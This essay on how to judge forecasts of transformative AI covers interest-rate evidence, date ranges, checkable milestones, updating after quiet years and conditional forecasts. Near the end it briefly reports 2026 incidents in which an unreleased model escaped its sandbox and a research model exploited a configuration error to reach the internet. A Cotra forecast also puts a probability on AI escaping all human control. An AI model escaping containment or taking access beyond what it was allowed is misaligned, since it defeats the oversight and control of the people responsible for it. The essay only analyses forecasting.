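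If many people expected the world to end soon, they would all have this reason to borrow and spend, and little reason to save. Lenders could then charge more. In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that we can therefore learn from interest rates whether investors expect transformative AI. They start from a standard formula for the interest rate after inflation:

interest rate ≈ *d* + *x* + *cg*

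*d* is people's ordinary impatience, *x* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the yearly growth in what people consume, and *c* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. Suppose *d* is 1%, *c* is 1 and *g* is 2%. With no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. A yearly extinction risk of 5% raises it to 8%. If AI instead poses no extinction risk and raises *g* to 20%, the rate is 21%, because people who will soon be rich have little reason to save.

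Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low long-term interest rates that investors weren't expecting transformative AI, whether safe or deadly, within about 30 years. They added that anyone who disagreed could profit by betting on higher rates. Interest rates are a stronger test than a $100 wager because far more money is at stake and professional investors lose money if they are wrong.

Critics can object that a well-informed minority may be too small to move a world market. A trader who expects extinction in 2035 can also profit in time to spend the money only if other investors come to agree with her before then. Until they do, the price reflects what most investors believe, and if they have never thought seriously about extinction, the price doesn't account for it. Market prices are therefore also subject to the problem of shared bias.

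Interest rates also change for other reasons. They can rise because governments borrow more or companies borrow to build data centres, even if nobody has changed their mind about extinction. A worker who fears that AI will take her job may save more, which pushes rates down. And because rates rise whether investors hope for sudden wealth or fear dying soon, we couldn't tell from a rise which they had in mind.

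Interest rates would reveal little about the disagreement over 2100, even if markets were perfectly informed. If the worried experts' 20% risk is spread evenly over the years from 2026, it comes to about 0.3% a year and would add about 0.3 percentage points to interest rates. The sceptics' 0.12% would add less than 0.002 points. Central banks often change their rates by nearly as much as this difference in a single meeting.

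## How to answer a demand for a date

Most people who worry about AI will be asked, "So when will it happen?" People ask this for different reasons, and an answer that satisfies one of them can be useless to another. A student choosing between a long doctorate and a job wants to know how much time she has. A sceptical scientist may not care about the year, and wants a prediction she can check soon to test the theory behind the warning. A columnist who has heard many warnings may want the person giving this one to risk looking foolish.

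### A range of years

The student needs probabilities for different periods more than a single year. In *Broad timelines*, Ord (2026) argues that nearly everyone should spread their probability over a wide range of dates. Well-informed people disagree about when transformative AI will come, so anyone with a narrow range must think many of her peers are badly mistaken. Those peers also have wide ranges. Kokotajlo is famous for early dates, and in the distribution Ord discusses, his most likely year for AI that equals top experts at virtually every mental task is 2028. But he gives it only a 27% chance of arriving by then, and a 10% chance of taking more than 25 years. Ord's own median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

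Ord thinks that giving a single year misleads people who have to plan. If Kokotajlo said "four years", most listeners would take him to mean between three and five. By Ord's count, Kokotajlo's distribution puts 28% on the current American presidential term, 35% on the next and 37% on later ones. A government that prepared only for the most likely term would have about a two in three chance of preparing for the wrong one.

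A range can also settle practical questions. Ord used to think it was too late to write another book, since a book takes about five years to have much effect. He now puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. One of his readers, who gives full automation of AI research a 50% chance within five years, agreed about wide ranges. But the reader thought most people should still prepare for an early arrival, because their work would achieve more in that case and would mostly remain useful if AI came late. The student therefore needs to know both how likely each period is and what each option would achieve in it.

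Officials can misuse a wide range of dates by picking whichever year suits them. Ord compares them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as usual because the experts also think it may not erupt. The list of mistakes accompanying his July interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), still includes *treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on*.

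Ord's range will be of little use to the sceptical scientist. If nothing has happened after five years, the evidence will favour someone who had ruled it out over Ord, but only by a factor of 1.25. Another reader complained that Ord's milestones, such as AI that could take over the world, are so vague that people will argue for years about whether they have passed. Ord replied that he knows of no precise definition that would suit his purpose. He could forecast when AI will be able to do 99% of today's remote jobs, but he would then have to work out how hard the last 1% are and how that date relates to the deadline for making AI safe. He seems right about this. The scientist may need a different forecast, because the most useful event to plan around may be one whose arrival nobody can verify.

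### Something to check sooner

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", with abilities matching Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt shows how a critic can respond to such a claim. He spells out what it implies, including AI that can do virtually all AI research without human help, and says the prediction will be clearly false if AI obviously can't do these things by the start of July 2027. Anthropic's wording varied between "we expect" and "could", so he assumes it meant a probability of about 50%, and he puts his own at 6%.

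If July 2027 comes without powerful AI, that will favour Greenblatt's forecast by a factor of about 1.9 (94% against 50%). He didn't want to wait that long for so little evidence, so he worked backwards from March 2027 to what Anthropic should expect on the way. In his reconstruction, AI makes Anthropic's research engineers 1.8 times as productive by March 2026, almost 3 times by June and 5 times by September. He expected about 1.75 times by the end of 2026. He said in advance that if the June figure came true, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by July 2027 from 6% to perhaps 15%. If progress fell between the two paths, he would expect powerful AI somewhat sooner than before, and he thought Anthropic should expect it later.

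This is a good answer to the scientist, but the speed-up proved hard to measure, as Greenblatt had warned. In August 2026 AI Futures Project listed several estimates of how much AI speeds up coding, which is only part of a research engineer's job. An Anthropic staff survey in April gave an average of 4 times, Kokotajlo estimated 2 times, and a METR study had found between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low. The staff survey suggests that Anthropic was on schedule, Kokotajlo's figure falls between the two paths, and METR's is below both. The test would have been better if Greenblatt and Anthropic had also agreed whose measurement to use.

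### A record that can embarrass its author

The columnist wants people to commit publicly to predictions and admit when they are wrong. Each year jessicata, a LessWrong user, collects other people's dated predictions about AI and grades the ones whose dates have passed. Most of the predictions about 2025 overestimated AI, though she points out that people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to expect AI to be impressive.

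Some entries are much easier to mark than others. One person gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous problems in mathematics, during 2025, and none did. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but he didn't say how that share should be measured. jessicata marked the prediction as false "in the relevant sense", and her readers argued about whether he had meant lines of code, code that big companies adopt, or code that is worth money.

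The list also includes Andrew Critch's 75% chance of artificial general intelligence by the end of 2028. He defines it as AI that can replace people, at lower cost, in most human jobs, giving more weight to powerful jobs. The columnist can quote this against him in 2029, but somebody will have to decide how powerful each job is. Two other people on the list avoided this kind of argument by naming a judge. They bet $1,000 on whether AI will have produced interesting mathematics by the end of 2030, and agreed to let a particular mathematician decide.

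In December 2024 Cotra registered predictions for the following year, and she later reported on the blog Planned Obsolescence how they had turned out. She had overestimated nearly every test score. She had also expected the leading AI companies' combined annualised revenue to reach about $17 billion, but it reached about $30.5 billion, though she suspects that the starting figure she was given was too low. Listing these errors is more informative than giving a single grade, because they suggest that she overestimated how well AI would do on tests and underestimated its commercial growth.

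Her forecasts for the end of 2026 have the same form but cover more alarming events:

| By the end of 2026 | Cotra's forecast |
|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | median $110 billion, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion |
| AI could organise a birthday party for about 20 children | about 80% |
| The leading company could dismiss its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed | 10% |
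| AI systems escape all human control, and even the US military couldn't regain it | 0.5% |

Cotra says she published these forecasts partly because some people act as if anyone who fears AI must predict that it will kill everyone almost immediately. She thinks nothing too crazy will happen in 2026. The columnist should be satisfied, since she has made many predictions that could prove wrong. But a quiet 2026 won't show whether her 0.5% was sensible, because someone who said 0% will have done almost no better.

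### When a refusal is enough

Yudkowsky and Soares decline to give a date because they think the endpoint is easier to predict than its timing. That's an adequate answer for someone whose decision doesn't depend on the date, such as a voter asking whether superintelligence would be dangerous at all. It's less helpful to a student deciding about a doctorate, because "I don't know when" means that AI might come next year or in 60 years.

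A person who refuses to give a date may still reveal one through her advice. Suppose a student is choosing between a doctorate and a job. The doctorate would do twice as much good as the job if she finishes it before transformative AI arrives, and none if she doesn't. An adviser who wants the student to do the most good, and tells her to take the job, must think there's more than a 50% chance that AI will arrive first. It would be fair to ask the adviser to defend that number, even if she has never stated it.

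A forecaster who refuses to give a date should still offer the scientist a test. Greenblatt's intermediate steps concern the speed of progress, but a forecaster could just as well predict how AI systems will respond when people try to correct them, without giving a year.

### Three quiet years

Once a forecaster has given probabilities, we can work out how much a quiet year should count against her. Suppose an early forecaster gives transformative AI a 20% chance each year, if it hasn't already arrived, and a late one gives it 3%. The early forecaster thought three years without it had a probability of 0.8³, or 51%. The late one thought it had a probability of 0.97³, or 91%. Three quiet years therefore favour the late forecaster by

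0.97³ ÷ 0.8³ ≈ 1.8

An observer who began with equal confidence in both should now be 64% confident in the late forecaster and 36% in the early one.

| Years without the event | Factor favouring the late forecaster | Confidence in the late forecaster | Observer's chance that it happens next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% | 10.7% |
| 3 | 1.8 | 64% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 2.6 | 72% | 7.7% |
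| 10 | 6.9 | 87% | 5.2% |

A feared year that passes quietly is only weak evidence against the early forecaster. After three quiet years, the observer can relax slightly, since the chance that transformative AI arrives in the next year has fallen from 11.5% to 9.1%. If it then arrives in the fourth year, that one success outweighs the three failures, and she should become 79% confident in the early forecaster.

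The evidence is weak because the early forecaster never said any particular year was likely. If she had given 90% to the first year, that year passing without the event would alone have favoured the late forecaster by a factor of almost ten.

### Warnings that came too early

Scott Alexander defends early warnings in a December 2024 essay with the example of a patient trying an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg might not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander argues that when something is bound to happen eventually, a person who warns that it might happen now hasn't been proved wrong if it doesn't.

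Whether he is right depends on how likely the doctor thought harm was. If she thought each dose had a 10% chance of doing harm, she saw a 73% chance that all three would be safe, and her reputation should hardly suffer. If she thought each had a 90% chance of doing harm, she saw only a 1 in 1,000 chance of that result, and the patient had good reason to stop listening. Alexander's doctor says only that she doesn't know whether the drug is safe, so her warnings are of the first kind. Many warnings about AI fall somewhere in between, often without a stated level of confidence.

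Readers of Astral Codex Ten objected that failed warnings must count for something eventually. One asked how many safe doses it should take before the doctor admits that the drug is harmless. A reply, evidently from Alexander, gave the example of Fidel Castro, whose death people could have wrongly predicted year after year. We could compare the hypotheses that Castro is an ordinary mortal and that he has found the Fountain of Youth. If he reaches 110, we should still be nearly sure that he is mortal, but at 150 we would have to reconsider.

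The Castro comparison works because we know how long people live. As another reader pointed out, we have no life table for AI, so nobody can say how long it would have to stay harmless before that became surprising. It isn't even clear whether to count in years, computing power or training data. If a forecaster counts in years, each quiet year is slight evidence against her forecast. If she counts in computing power, she can argue that the good behaviour of smaller models is little evidence of how each new record-breaking model will behave. Either measure might be reasonable, but she should choose one before the results come in.

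A forecaster should also say when her range ends, because otherwise she can stay confident indefinitely. One reader gives the example of someone who is 99% sure that an event will happen in the next 1,000 days and thinks every day equally likely. After 500 days without the event, she should still be 98% sure that it will happen by day 1,000, but after 990 she should be only about 50% sure.

### Moving the date

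Critics are most suspicious of a forecaster whose date keeps moving away. In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed the end of the world. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* answers that some of them had compared his old most likely year with a newer median, and it lists his medians for artificial general intelligence since 2018. These are some of them:

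| When Kokotajlo gave it | Median |
|---|---|
| November 2020 | 2030 |
| August 2021 | 2029 |
| December 2022 | 2027 |
| February 2025 | 2028 |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 |

Counting from December 2022, his date moved about three and a half years later in just over three years, which looks like endless postponement, but counting from November 2020, it moved by only about half a year in five. Before that it had moved sharply earlier, since his median in 2018 seems to have been around 2070. Every change he made between February 2025 and January 2026 was a postponement, but according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his date for the full automation of coding then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. So the record doesn't support the charge that he only ever postpones.

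A forecaster whose predicted date keeps moving back needn't be dishonest. If she gives the event a 20% chance of happening each year, her median will always be about three years away. She should still lose a little credibility each year it doesn't happen, and more if she gave it a much higher chance each time or won't say what chance she gave it.

When a forecast names a year and the event doesn't happen, this can also harm people who never named that year. Ord expects some of this harm in 2027, because so many people have heard of *AI 2027* and many media reports treated it as a sharp prediction. One of his readers thought *AI 2027* should have used a later year to be safe. Another replied that it may be prudent to warn people about a danger that could come much sooner than they expect, even if it probably won't. A forecaster can address both concerns by stating the year's probability along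 with the warning.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

People who warn of a catastrophe usually hope to be wrong. Their forecast can be self-defeating, meaning that it looks false because a government believed it and removed the danger.

Suppose a forecaster thinks an AI catastrophe has a 60% chance if governments don't restrict AI and a 10% chance if they do. Suppose also that governments take her so seriously that the chance of a restriction equals whatever number she publishes. If she publishes 60%, the real chance of catastrophe falls to

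0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%

If she publishes 30% instead, fewer governments act and the real chance rises to 45%. Only a forecast of 40% would still be correct after everyone had read it. But a reader who saw only the 40% would miss her main point, that a restriction would cut the danger to a sixth. She can avoid the problem by publishing two conditional forecasts, 60% without a restriction and 10% with one, because neither depends on how many people believe her.

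A conditional forecast can sometimes be partly tested even when its condition didn't hold, as with the "millennium bug" of 2000. Programmers had warned that computers storing years as two digits would fail when 99 became 00. Companies and governments spent a great deal on repairs, and very little went wrong. Some people concluded that the warning had been a hoax, and others that the repairs had worked. Programmers had better evidence, because they could set a computer's clock forward before the date and watch unrepaired software fail. That tested the claim for single machines, but it didn't show that society would have collapsed without the repairs. Some countries that spent much less also had little trouble.

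Nobody can skip ahead to check a forecast about superintelligence. If people restrict AI and survive, critics of the restriction will say the danger was imaginary, and those who warned of it will say they averted it. The best evidence would then be about the steps that would lead to catastrophe, such as whether the last systems before the restriction were becoming harder to control.

The forecaster has to state her condition in advance, because otherwise she can use it to remove her failures. Suppose she gives 70% to each of ten events and only four happen. She then says that four of the six misses shouldn't count because somebody had slowed things down. Her record is now four out of six, or 67%, and she looks well calibrated. If she had stated the condition beforehand, she would also have had to exclude any successes that came despite a slowdown.

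### The pauses of 2026

In August 2026 AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts would assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no slowdown from government intervention, for example. It admitted it hadn't been clear about this before. Its supplementary materials had implied that its dates allowed for slowdowns, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about it, and some had assumed there would be none. They have since edited those materials.

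They argue that a forecast with this condition is more informative than one that tries to guess how much people will slow AI down. That's true for a government deciding whether to intervene, since it needs to know what will happen if it doesn't. The student needs a forecast that accounts for a possible slowdown. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, gives coding a 60% chance of being fully automated by January 2030. If the student thinks there is a 30% chance of a serious slowdown, which would cut that chance to 20%, her own figure should be 48%.

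The condition soon mattered, because OpenAI paused training its most advanced models twice that year. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported the first pause in August, after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October. The pause had lasted 11 days, according to the company's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

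Taken literally, the condition "as fast as is technically feasible" failed when OpenAI first paused in 2026. The two pauses were far too short to explain a delay of years, though a defender could cite them to say the forecast never applied if coding isn't fully automated by January 2030. Halstead's 60% is spread over about 40 months, an average of 1.5 percentage points a month, so even a whole month of lost progress should lower his figure only to about 58% or 59%.

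The total delay may be longer than the pauses themselves, because OpenAI also moved resources towards safety and barred its research systems from the internet, and measures like these could slow its work long after training resumed. It's debatable whether they count as a deliberate slowdown. If developers can't use a model until they can contain it, containing it is part of the technical work, and a forecast of technically feasible progress should already allow for the time it takes. Halstead himself says that AI's poor judgement or misbehaviour might become the bottleneck in automating coding.

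The forecasters could settle most of this now. Readers should interpret forecasts made before August 2026 using the original supplementary materials, which implied that the dates already allowed for slowdowns. For later forecasts, Halstead could say that his date moves one day later for each day the leading company stops training, and that the forecast lapses only if a law or treaty limits training for at least six months. He would also have to say how much time he allows for tighter security, and his figure would be much more credible if he gave it before 2030.
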